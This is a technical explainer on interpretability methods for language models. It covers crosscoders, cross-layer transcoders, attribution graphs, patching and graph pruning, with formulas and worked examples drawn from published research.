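$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l} W^{l}_{enc}\, a^{l} + b_{enc}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{l} = W^{l}_{dec}\, f + b^{l}_{dec}$$

Here $a^l$ is the activity at layer *l*. The feature strengths *f* are shared, while each feature has a separate direction at every layer. What makes it the same feature throughout is that it is active on the same tokens, so its direction is free to drift. The loss is

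$$L = \sum_{l} \|a^{l} - \hat{a}^{l}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_{l} \|W^{l}_{dec,i}\|$$

The penalty on a feature includes a term for every layer it writes to. A feature of strength 1 with directions of length 1 at four layers has a penalty of $4\lambda$, the same as four separate SAE features. Researchers can therefore compare the loss directly with that of separate SAEs. Treating the four directions as one long vector would give a penalty of only $2\lambda$.

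Lindsey and colleagues compared one crosscoder for all the layers of their 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which means the layers share a lot of structure. Finding that structure took computation. When a lot of computation was used, the crosscoder needed about twice as much training as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Its clearest advantage was in describing the whole model at once, because it needed far fewer active features for a given accuracy.

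Most of its features were strongest at one layer and weaker on either side, often fading gradually. This pattern could arise if several layers build a feature together, or if a single layer creates it and later layers amplify it. The lengths of the decoder directions cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A crosscoder's decoder lengths can also give a misleading picture of which layers a feature depends on. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers of four small models and measured how evenly each feature was spread across the layers. Their score is the sum of a feature's dependence on each layer divided by its largest dependence on any one layer, so it runs from 1 (a single layer) to 8 (all equally). The average score was above 7 when they measured dependence by decoder length, but about 2 when they blanked out the input from one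 layer at a time and recorded how much each feature's activity changed.

A low score isn't necessarily a problem, because if one layer creates a feature and the rest pass it along unchanged, the encoder may need to read only one of them. More worryingly, the narrow features mostly responded to surface patterns such as digits and punctuation, while the broad ones tracked concepts such as US states. Demou and colleagues changed the training by hiding randomly chosen layers from the encoder while still requiring the crosscoder to reconstruct them, and by making the weights for different layers share a common set of components. Reconstruction error fell by 25–50%, and a language model rated 3 to 13 times as many features as coherent.

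A crosscoder that reads every layer can mark a feature as active at an early layer based on activity in a later one. This reverses the order of the model's computation, which is a problem for studying causes. A weakly causal crosscoder prevents this by letting each feature read from one layer and rebuild only that layer and later ones. If a feature at layer 10 depends on one computed at layer 1, a researcher can then trace it directly to layer 1 instead of through copies at the eight layers between. Lindsey and colleagues found that this version needed three to four times as many features as the unrestricted one to perform equally well, though it was slightly more compute-efficient.

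McDougall and colleagues include weakly causal crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2 for all five sizes of Gemma 3. Each crosscoder covers four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. To save training time, they initialize each crosscoder with features from the finished single-layer dictionaries before training it. Joining these dictionaries together produced many features for the same concept, so they go through the layers in order and, each time they select a feature, exclude the most similar features in later layers. They measure similarity as the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction, which shows how strongly the first would activate the second.

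### Cross-layer transcoders

A weakly causal crosscoder describes what the residual stream contains, but not how the MLPs produced it. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) combines the crosscoder's one-way structure with the transcoder's task of predicting MLP outputs.

| Dictionary | Where a feature reads | What it helps to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | One layer | The same activity |
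| Unrestricted crosscoder | All covered layers | All covered layers |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | One layer | That layer and later ones |
| Per-layer transcoder (PLT) | The stream at one layer | That layer's MLP output |
| Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) | The stream at one layer | The MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

Ameisen and colleagues compute the strengths of the features at layer $\ell$ from the residual stream $x^\ell$:

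$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{enc}\, x^{\ell})$$

The prediction for that layer's MLP output then adds up contributions from the features of this layer and every earlier one:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{dec}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Layer 3, for example, needs three decoders, one each for the features of layers 1, 2 and 3. The total number of decoders grows with the square of the number of layers, so CLTs take a lot of compute for deep models.

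Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first is the reconstruction error over all layers:

$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2$$

The second is a sparsity penalty:

$$L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\big(c\, \|W^{\ell}_{dec,i}\|\, a^{\ell}_i\big)$$

Here $W^{\ell}_{dec,i}$ is all of a feature's decoder directions joined into one long vector, and *c* is a constant. Multiplying the feature's strength by this vector's length prevents training from lowering the penalty just by shrinking the strength and lengthening the vector. The tanh function is nearly linear near zero and levels off at 1. Its value is 0.10 at 0.1 but 0.995 at 3, so a clearly active feature adds about $\lambda$ to the penalty, and making it stronger adds almost nothing more. The penalty therefore behaves much like a count of active features and largely avoids the shrinkage that an L1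 penalty causes.

The sparsity penalty also favors merging features across layers. If seven MLPs write the same concept, seven per-layer features incur a total penalty of up to $7\lambda$, while one cross-layer feature that writes to all seven layers incurs at most $\lambda$. This difference favors merging whether or not the model computes the concept only once.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on their 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest gave these results:

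| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Active features per token (L0) | 88 | 235 |

The Haiku CLT left nearly twice as large a share of the MLP outputs unexplained, even though it had three times as many features and used more than twice as many per token. CLTs for open models have errors of a similar size. Draye and colleagues report that their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B explain about 70–80% of the variance in the activity.

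A stricter test is to replace every MLP at once and run the model. Small errors then accumulate, because each layer's features are computed from a residual stream that earlier errors have altered. With the 10-million-feature CLT in place of its MLPs, the 18-layer model's most likely next token matched the original model's in about 50% of cases. The test included only cases where the original model had been right but less than 80% confident. This excludes easy tokens, where agreement is probably higher, and tokens the original model got wrong, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary text.

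### Seven Copenhagens

Ameisen and colleagues used both kinds of transcoder to trace the 18-layer model's answer to the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose correct continuation is "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders (PLTs), they found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. With the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), all of these collapsed into features at layer 1.

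For a capital-city analogy, the average path from the input tokens to the output, weighted by path strength, had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. Each dictionary set contained 10 million features. Shorter paths leave fewer features to interpret and are less likely to be broken by a feature missing from the dictionary. If each feature had an independent 90% chance of being in the dictionary, a chain of seven would be complete less than half the time.

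Ameisen and colleagues compute a replacement score, the share of the influence on the output that they can trace back to the input tokens instead of to reconstruction errors. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the score was 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for PLTs. A more lenient measure, which gives partial credit for each feature whose inputs are mostly explained, was almost the same for both, at 0.80 and 0.78. Path length could account for much of the gap in replacement scores. If about a fifth of the influence is lost to errors at every step, roughly 60% remains after 2.3 steps and 40% after 3.7. This estimate is rough because the path lengths come from a different prompt.

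A CLT has many more parameters than PLTs with the same number of features, which gives it an advantage in the comparison so far. Ameisen and colleagues report that with equal training compute, CLTs did better on some measures and about as well on others. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint set of replications, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, which compared many designs on GPT-2. CLTs generally had better replacement scores than PLTs for the same number of active features, even with equal numbers of parameters, though the difference was not dramatic. CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B.

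The groups also tried to get the same benefit with less compute. A skip connection looked promising because its linear term at each later layer can carry an earlier feature forward, much as a CLT's extra decoders do. Skip PLTs reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately, but on GPT-2 their replacement scores improved only when very few features were active. The researchers suspect that the linear term also carries forward the errors of earlier layers. On Llama, the skip version seemed to help somewhat, though less than a CLT. Google DeepMind's description of skip connections as "strictly beneficial" is therefore hard to accept for circuit work, where lower reconstruction error is not the goal in itself.

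Sharing weights had mixed results. In an "incremental" CLT, all features that write to a given layer's MLP output use that layer's single decoder, and encoders at successive layers add to a feature's strength. This performed about as well as PLTs with the same number of parameters. With a skip connection, it matched CLTs of equal size, which the researchers could not yet explain. Another version reused one direction for a feature at every layer, with an adjustable scale and offset for each, and did no better than the incremental design.

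Training directly for the model's final predictions did not raise the replacement score either. The researchers fine-tuned skip PLTs to bring GPT-2's predictions with all of them in place closer to its normal predictions. The divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. A set of features can evidently imitate the output better while tracing slightly less of it back to the input.

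The advantage of CLTs may also depend on the kind of model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found little difference between CLTs and PLTs in an image model, and favors CLTs mainly because they make contributions between layers explicit. According to Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's joint review, it is an open problem why cross-layer connections help and what they correspond to in the original model.

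### What a collapsed chain hides

The per-layer transcoder (PLT) version of the Copenhagen prompt contained more than seven copies of one feature. The Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) version shows none of this. If the model works this way, the CLT produces the right MLP outputs but computes them differently from the model.

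The difference would show up if a researcher erased "Copenhagen" from the stream after layer 3. If each MLP strengthens "Copenhagen" only because it is already in the stream, the MLP at layer 4 then has nothing to strengthen, and the signal stops. In the CLT, the layer 1 feature has already been active, so it still contributes to layers 4, 5 and 6. The CLT and the real model can match perfectly on undisturbed text, so a low reconstruction error cannot rule out this mismatch, and only interventions on the real model can.

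The same ambiguity affects any claim that a feature "persists". In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) used CLTs to trace how concepts such as toxicity become detectable inside Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They found a shared core of features that appear early and last through the network. A CLT's decoders can show that later MLPs keep adding to such a feature, but not what causes them to. PLTs keep those intermediate steps, and the PLT version of the Copenhagen prompt revealed the loop with Denmark, but PLT paths are longer and have more breaks.

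## How are the connections between features calculated?

With a dictionary for every layer, researchers can see which features are active on a prompt, but they still have to work out how those features affect one another. This is hard because a transformer contains several nonlinear steps, and a feature's effect through each one depends on the step's other inputs. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a modified copy of the model for one prompt, in which every step between two features is linear. They can then calculate each connection exactly, but the result describes the copy and may not hold for the original model.

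### The local replacement model

The starting point is the replacement model, in which transcoder features take the place of the MLPs. Its predictions often differ from the original's, so on many prompts it would explain an answer that the original never gave. The local replacement model fixes this for a single prompt in three steps:

1. Replace every MLP with transcoder features.
2. Add back the reconstruction error. Researchers run the original model on the prompt and record, for each layer and token position, the difference between the MLP's true output and the features' version of it. If the MLP wrote (3.0, 1.0) and the features give (2.5, 1.2), the error is (0.5, −0.2). The copy adds this vector as a constant, so every layer receives the same residual stream as in the original and errors cannot accumulate.
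3. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators, the numbers the model divides the stream by when it rescales it for each layer. The copy uses the values from the original run and never recomputes them.

On this prompt, the copy reproduces all of the original's activity and logits exactly. The constants would be wrong for any other prompt, so each prompt needs its own copy.

The third step makes the connections linear. Between one feature and the next, the copy only adds vectors, divides them by constants, and passes them through attention heads, which multiply them by fixed attention weights and fixed matrices. If a feature doubles in strength, its direct contribution to a later feature doubles too. The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's activation function, such as JumpReLU, which has a threshold. A path through a third feature includes that feature's activation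 function, so it counts as an indirect effect, and the graph shows it as two separate connections.

In the real model, strengthening a feature could also change which tokens the attention heads attend to and how much normalization scales down the residual stream. The calculated connections leave out both effects, which matters most when the computation of interest happens in the attention heads.

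### Why an exact match proves little

The error correction guarantees that the copy matches the original exactly, however poor the features are. Even a dictionary with no features would give an exact match, because the errors would then contain the MLPs' entire outputs. Features that need almost no correction may still compute those outputs differently from the model, as the collapsed Copenhagen chain illustrated.

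Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point but can diverge from it elsewhere. For example, $x^2$ and $2x - 1$ have the same value and slope at $x = 1$, but at $x = 3$ they equal 9 and 5. Mechanistic faithfulness is how similarly the copy and the original respond when researchers make the same change in both.

### Nodes and edges

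An attribution graph describes the local replacement model's computation on one prompt. It has four types of node:

- Embedding nodes stand for the tokens of the prompt.
- Feature nodes stand for active features, with a separate node for each position where a feature is active.
- Error nodes stand for the reconstruction errors, one for each layer and position.
- Logit nodes stand for the candidates for the next token. In Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, these are the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if a smaller number already covers 95% of the probability.

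Edges run from embeddings, features and errors to features and logits. No edges run into an error node, because the error is a recorded constant, so the graph can show what an error contributes but not what caused it.

The edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* is the source's activation multiplied by a weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^T J_\ell\, e_t$$

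Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the decoder direction the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the encoder direction the target reads with. A cross-layer feature writes at several layers, so the formula adds up everything it writes before the target's layer. For a per-layer feature, the sum has only one term. For an embedding or error node, the recorded vector replaces both the activation and the decoder direction.

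The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how the frozen network carries a vector from the place where the source writes to the place where the target reads. It is a sum over all the paths between them:

$$J_\ell = \sum_{p} \pi_p$$

Each path goes up one layer at a time. At each layer, it either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the head's attention share and its matrix $W_{OV}$. The product of these steps is $\pi_p$. (The constant scaling from normalisation is left out here for simplicity.)

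The 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues found features at the word "Digital" that promote "say D" features at the end of the prompt. The residual stream never moves information between positions, so these edges must pass through attention heads. If a head at the last position gives 50% of its attention to "Digital", and its matrix turns the source feature's direction into one whose dot product with the target's encoder direction is 1.2, this path adds 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 to the weight. With 25% of the head's attention, it would add 0.3. Weights that involve attention therefore change from prompt to prompt, while the part that runs only through the residual stream is the fixed virtual weight.

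### A worked example

Suppose the "Digital" feature, A, has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6 to the target. Another feature, B, inhibits the target, and the embedding and error nodes each make a small contribution. All the numbers are invented.

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Feature B | 1.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Embedding | | | 0.3 |
| Error node | | | 0.1 |
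| Total input to the target | | | 1.0 |

The incoming edges always add up to the target's input before its activation function. Here the total of 1.0 is above the target's threshold of 0.5, so the JumpReLU leaves it unchanged and the target's activation is 1.0. That activation appears in the formula for the target's own outgoing edges.

The threshold still matters if a feature's activation changes. Halving A's activation would reduce its edge from 1.2 to 0.6 and the total to 0.4, which would switch the target off. The edge of 1.2 therefore measures A's contribution to the target's input on this prompt, but it does not directly show how much the target's activation would change if A were weaker.

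An edge also leaves out the effects one feature has on another through other features. Hanna and Ameisen studied how Qwen-3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". They found features for "accountant" that promote features for saying "a" or "an", which then promote the article. Strengthening features for the planned noun greatly improved the Qwen models' choice of "an" in cases they had got wrong. But when Hanna and Ameisen blocked the indirect route by freezing all other features, strengthening the noun features made the results worse as often as better, so the direct edges alone would have been a poor explanation of why "accountant" mattered.

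### One backward pass per target

There are too many paths to add up one at a time. With eight heads per layer and ten layers between two features, there are $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, paths that stay at a single position. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, adds up all the paths at once.

To calculate the connections to a target, the software places the target's encoder direction at the point where the target reads the residual stream and sends it backwards through the frozen network. Each attention head passes part of the vector to earlier positions, and the residual stream copies it down to the layer below. This gives a vector at every earlier layer and position that shows how much the target's input would rise for each unit written in each direction. A node's edge to the target is the dot product of this vector with what the node wrote there. A cross-layer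 feature needs one dot product for each layer it writes to.

A single backward pass gives every edge into one target. The software blocks the gradient at the MLPs' outputs, so the edges include only direct effects. It repeats the pass for each feature and logit. For a logit, the pass starts from the token's row of the output matrix minus the average row, because raising all logits equally would not change the probabilities.

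The total amount of computation grows with the number of active features, so Hanna and Ameisen calculated incoming edges for no more than the 7,500 most influential ones. Building a graph took seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for the one with 14 billion.

### How much do the features explain?

If most of the influence in a graph comes from error nodes, the features explain little. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores. Both start by taking the absolute values of the edges and rescaling the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1. In the worked example, the absolute values sum to 2.2, so A supplies 55% of the target's input, B 27%, the embedding 14% and the error node 5%.

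If *M* is the matrix of these shares, the influence of one node on another over all paths is the corresponding entry of

$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

The first term covers direct edges, the second covers paths of two edges, and so on.

The replacement score, used earlier to compare CLTs with PLTs, counts only influence that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens rather than to an error node. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that comes from features or embeddings, averaged over the graph with more weight given to nodes that influence the output more.

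To see the difference, suppose the target is the only input to the logit. Suppose also that A gets 60% of its input from embeddings and 40% from errors, while B gets half from each. The replacement score adds up the routes that reach the tokens:

$$0.55 \times 0.6 + 0.27 \times 0.5 + 0.14 \approx 0.60$$

Completeness is the average of the well-explained shares, weighted by influence. The shares are 100% for the logit, 95% for the target, 60% for A and 50% for B, and the influences are 1, 1, 0.55 and 0.27, so completeness is about 0.86. Unlike the replacement score, completeness gives partial credit for an explanation that breaks off further back. That is how the CLT and PLTs could have almost the same completeness on the "Examiner interviews" prompt (0.80 and 0.78) but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37).

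Draye and colleagues report higher scores for CLTs on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, with replacement around 0.8 and completeness around 0.95. Comparing scores from different prompts is risky, though, because Der and colleagues found that both scores rose as conversations grew from two turns to six, for reasons they could not yet explain. Readers can also confuse these scores with the ones Neuronpedia calculates for part of a graph, which have the same names. According to the glossary of *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), those scores count only influence through features that someone has grouped.

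The scores also ignore signs, so they count both A and B as influence even though the two push the target in opposite directions. Both scores describe the local replacement model, so a high value is not evidence that the original model works the same way. Draye and colleagues also tried training dictionaries directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy.

### Patching, exact and approximate

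Before attribution graphs, researchers mostly looked for circuits by changing the real model and watching its output. In activation patching, they run the model on one text but give one component the value it has on a contrasting text. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, give the example of "The teacher" and "The teachers", with the output measured as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The component's effect is

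$$m(x_{clean} \mid a = a_{patch}) - m(x_{clean})$$

where *m* is the output measure and *a* is the component's value. If giving a neuron its plural value moves the model strongly towards "are", the neuron matters for agreement. Later layers respond as they normally would, including their attention patterns, so the result is a true effect in the real model. But it combines all the routes from the component to the output, and each component needs a separate run.

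Attribution patching estimates the same effects from the gradient, which is the slope of the output measure with respect to each component:

$$\nabla_a m \cdot (a_{patch} - a_{clean})$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component at once. The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant throughout the change, and thresholds break this assumption. In the worked example, setting A to zero lowers the target's activation by 1.0, but the slope predicts a fall of 1.2. If A starts at 1, the target is off and its slope is zero, so the method predicts that raising A to 2 will have no effect, but this actually raises the target's activation to 1.0. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two kinds of failure that make attribution patching miss important components, but it still clearly beat the other fast methods they tested.

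Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to nonlinearities in the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the component's own curvature made it worse. Their alternative adds a second-order term for the whole network:

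$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^T H \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the component's value, and *H* describes how the slope changes. Applying this correction in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B.

A remedy that needs less computation relies on the errors of many components having the same sign on a single prompt. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch a sample of components exactly and shift the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same amount of computation to check the largest estimates.

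Attribution graphs also use gradients, but they need no such correction because the slopes between features in the local replacement model are constant. That model freezes the nonlinearities that Zhang and Wang blame, or replaces them with features. Attribution patching therefore approximates effects in the original model, while an attribution graph calculates them exactly in a modified one. Neither method is clearly better, because the graph separates direct effects from indirect ones but can be wrong about the original model where the two models differ.

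### From sparse feature circuits to attribution graphs

Patching works on any component. Early circuits consisted of attention heads and neurons, which are hard to interpret. Marks and colleagues patched features instead. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a very small model. They then rewrote each activity vector as the sum of its active features and an error term. This leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes each feature and error term a node they could patch. Attribution graphs use error nodes in much the same way.

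Marks and colleagues mostly estimated effects with integrated gradients, which combine the slopes at ten points between the two values instead of using the slope at a single point. Plain attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the earliest layers. They kept the nodes and edges with the largest effects and tested the resulting circuit by setting everything outside it to its average value. They started this test at layer 2 because the earliest layers mostly handle specific tokens.

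In feature circuits for subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 to account for half. This comparison overstates the features' advantage, because some of the nodes are error terms, and one error term can carry far more information than a neuron. Removing the residual stream's error terms severely disrupted the model. Marks and colleagues also wanted a circuit small enough to label by hand for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", and they settled for one with 86 nodes that accounted for 21% of the performance.

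The edges in these circuits still pass through the original MLPs, so they are estimates. In their transcoder circuits, Dunefsky and colleagues avoid this by using the fixed weights between transcoder features along the residual stream. To trace connections through an attention head, they send the later feature's encoder direction backwards through the head's $W_{OV}$ matrix and multiply by the attention weight, as in a backward pass. They build a circuit by starting from one feature, keeping its strongest inputs, and repeating this for each input they keep. This can miss a feature that matters through many weak connections.

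Ameisen and colleagues kept the core of this method and extended it to cross-layer transcoders. They also added error nodes and chose which nodes to keep based on their influence over the whole graph, instead of choosing them one step at a time.

### Open tools

Anthropic has not released the software it uses to train its own dictionaries, but in May 2025 it published circuit-tracer, a library that others can use to compute attribution graphs for open models (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme developed the library, and the research group Decode Research built it into Neuronpedia, where people can use it without writing code.

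The *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) takes a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt, and computes the graph. It then displays the graph for labelling and lets the user change features to test the explanation. Transcoders are often much larger than the model they describe, so the library keeps their decoders on disk until they are needed. This lets it trace Gemma 2 2B on a graphics card with 15 GB of memory. The version described in the paper supported models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open tools had stopped at 2 billion. A later version added transcoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters and for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

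Hanna and colleagues used the library to repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B and again found "Texas" features between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they suppressed these and activated "California" features, the most likely answer changed from "Austin" (44%) to "Sacramento" (30%). The change required strong interventions. They set the Texas features to −4 times their normal strength and the California features to 10 times theirs.

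Other groups have built on the library. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses it to compute graphs across languages. Draye and colleagues' CLT-Forge trains cross-layer transcoders and passes them to circuit-tracer. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has published a separate implementation of the same algorithm.

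## How are features and connections grouped and simplified?

An attribution graph is too large to read in full. The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 235 active features per token, so a 20-token prompt gives 4,700 feature nodes. Edges run only to later layers and never to earlier positions in the text, but more than five million are still possible if each layer has a similar number of features. To make their graphs readable, Ameisen and colleagues first use software to remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output, then group similar nodes by hand.

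### Pruning

Pruning uses the same measure of influence over all paths as the replacement and completeness scores, $B = (I - M)^{-1} - I$. Each entry of *M* is a source's share of a target's input, ignoring signs, with targets as rows and sources as columns. A logit's row of *B* gives the influence of every node on that logit. If the graph has several logits, the software averages their rows, weighted by probability. It then ranks the nodes and keeps the most influential ones, up to 80% of the total influence.

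Suppose a graph has one logit and three features, P, Q and R. P and R both feed Q, and all three feed the logit.

| | P | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge to Q | 3 | −2 | |
| Edge to the logit | 1 | −1 | 8 |
| Share of Q's input | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Share of the logit's input | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Influence on the logit over all paths | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.8 |
| Share of total influence | 32% | 23% | 44% |

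P's influence is its direct share of the logit (0.1) plus its share of Q (0.6) times Q's share of the logit (0.8), which comes to 0.58. P and R have equally strong direct edges to the logit, so their influence differs only because of their paths through Q. Q and P together account for 77% of the influence. Adding R would bring the total above 80%, so the software removes R.

R has influence here only because the calculation ignores the signs of edges. Ameisen and colleagues mention an alternative that sets negative edges to zero, which would give R no influence.

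The second step prunes edges. The software recalculates the shares for the remaining nodes and scores each edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence. A logit's influence is its probability, which is 1 in this example. With R removed, P supplies all of Q's input, and Q supplies eight ninths of the logit's. The edges from P to Q and from Q to the logit each score 0.89, and the direct edge from P to the logit scores 0.11. The software keeps the highest-scoring edges until their scores add up to 98% of the total. The first two edges reach only 94%, so it keeps all three. If the direct edge had supplied less than about 4% of the logit's input, the software would have removed it.

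Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand and call the choice arbitrary. With these settings, the number of nodes typically falls by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by about 500, while completeness falls by only about 20%. (The scores of a pruned graph treat the removed nodes as errors.) They give these results for one acronym prompt at four node thresholds:

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
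|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The first cuts lower completeness only slightly. Going from 236 nodes to 137 removes 99 nodes and lowers it by 0.04. Going from 55 to 27 removes only 28 nodes but lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node.

For long prompts, the software can avoid calculating the whole graph, most of which would be discarded. It starts from the logits and repeatedly calculates the inputs of whichever nodes currently seem most influential, treating all unexplored nodes as errors. It stops when it has explored a set number of nodes.

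### How sparse the dictionary should be

Researchers could also get smaller graphs by training the dictionary to use fewer features per token. The joint review by Lindsey and colleagues compares this approach with pruning on GPT-2, varying both the sparsity of the CLTs and the amount of pruning. For a given final graph size, combining the two gave higher replacement scores than leaving a very sparse dictionary unpruned or pruning a dense one very heavily. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the dictionary should have about 5 to 10 times as many active features per token as the final graph.

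This makes sense because pruning can remove the features that don't matter for one output, whereas the sparsity penalty applies to all text during training and isn't tailored to any particular question.

### Supernodes in the acronym example

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Many nodes do nearly the same thing, so Ameisen and colleagues merge them by hand into supernodes. Their main example is the acronym prompt mentioned earlier, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", for which the 18-layer model gives "DAG" a probability of 99%.

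Three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. For the acronym, only the word's first letter, D, matters, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat them as one unit, "Digital".

The benefit is clear from a single feature in the supernode "say DA_", where the underscore stands for any letter. In the graph that Ameisen and colleagues published, this feature has 35 inputs. Adding up the absolute shares within each group gives:

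| Source | Nodes | Share of the feature's input |
|---|---|---|
| "Analytics" | 4 | 25% |
| "Digital" | 3 | 16% |
| Error nodes | 5 | 14% |
| "say D_" | 3 | 11% |
| "say/continue an acronym" | 2 | 6% |
| "say _A" | 1 | 4% |
| "Group" | 3 | 2% |
| All other nodes | 14 | 21% |

The feature promotes D followed by A, and its largest inputs come from the two words that supply those letters. As expected, "Group" contributes almost no input.

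The complete simplified graph has three main paths. "Digital" activates features that promote D as the first missing letter, "Analytics" activates features that promote A as the second, and "Group" activates features that promote G as the third. These paths lead to "say DAG", which promotes the output. Each of these three words also has a direct edge to the output. Other supernodes indicate that the text is in an acronym and that the acronym already has its N. "National" has very little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, an effect the graph leaves out.

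Researchers group features into "supernodes" if they are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens, or have similar edges, depending on the claim the researchers want to make. They generally want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction. In the table, the three "Group" features don't quite meet the second condition, because one promotes the "say DA_" feature and two inhibit it, though all three effects are tiny.

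A supernode can include a feature that has several unrelated meanings, as long as one of them matters for the prompt. For a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, one supernode contains features for the name "Michael", his full name, and other celebrities, along with a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to Jordan.

The flexibility that makes supernodes useful also makes them hard to check. Ameisen and colleagues don't measure how coherent their groups are, and leave readers to judge. They also chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams often omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that activate when the prompt is a maths problem. A completeness score of 0.70 therefore applies to the pruned graph, and the simplified diagram may explain considerably less. Researchers check supernodes mainly by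 suppressing or strengthening them in the real model.

### Edges between supernodes

The simplified graph also needs edges between groups. For a source group *S* and a target group *T*, the edge is

$$\frac{\sum_{t \in T} x_t \sum_{s \in S} M_{t,s}}{\sum_{t \in T} x_t}$$

Here $M_{t,s}$ is the share of node *t*'s input that comes from node *s*, and $x_t$ is the fraction of *t*'s input that comes from outside its own group. The formula adds up what each member of *T* receives from *S*, then averages over the members, giving more weight to those that get more of their input from outside the group.

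Suppose *T* has two members. The first gets all its input from outside the group, including 40% from *S*. The second gets 80% of its input from the first and only 10% from *S*. Their weights are 1 and 0.2, so the edge is (1 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 1.2 = 0.35. A plain average would be 0.25, which would understate the role of *S* because the second member mostly passes on what the first receives.

### Why one concept takes many features

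Much of the grouping is needed because one concept can be split across several features. Ameisen and colleagues tested this with twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". They found no general "say during" feature active on all twelve, only features that were each active on some of the prompts. Larger CLTs had more specific features.

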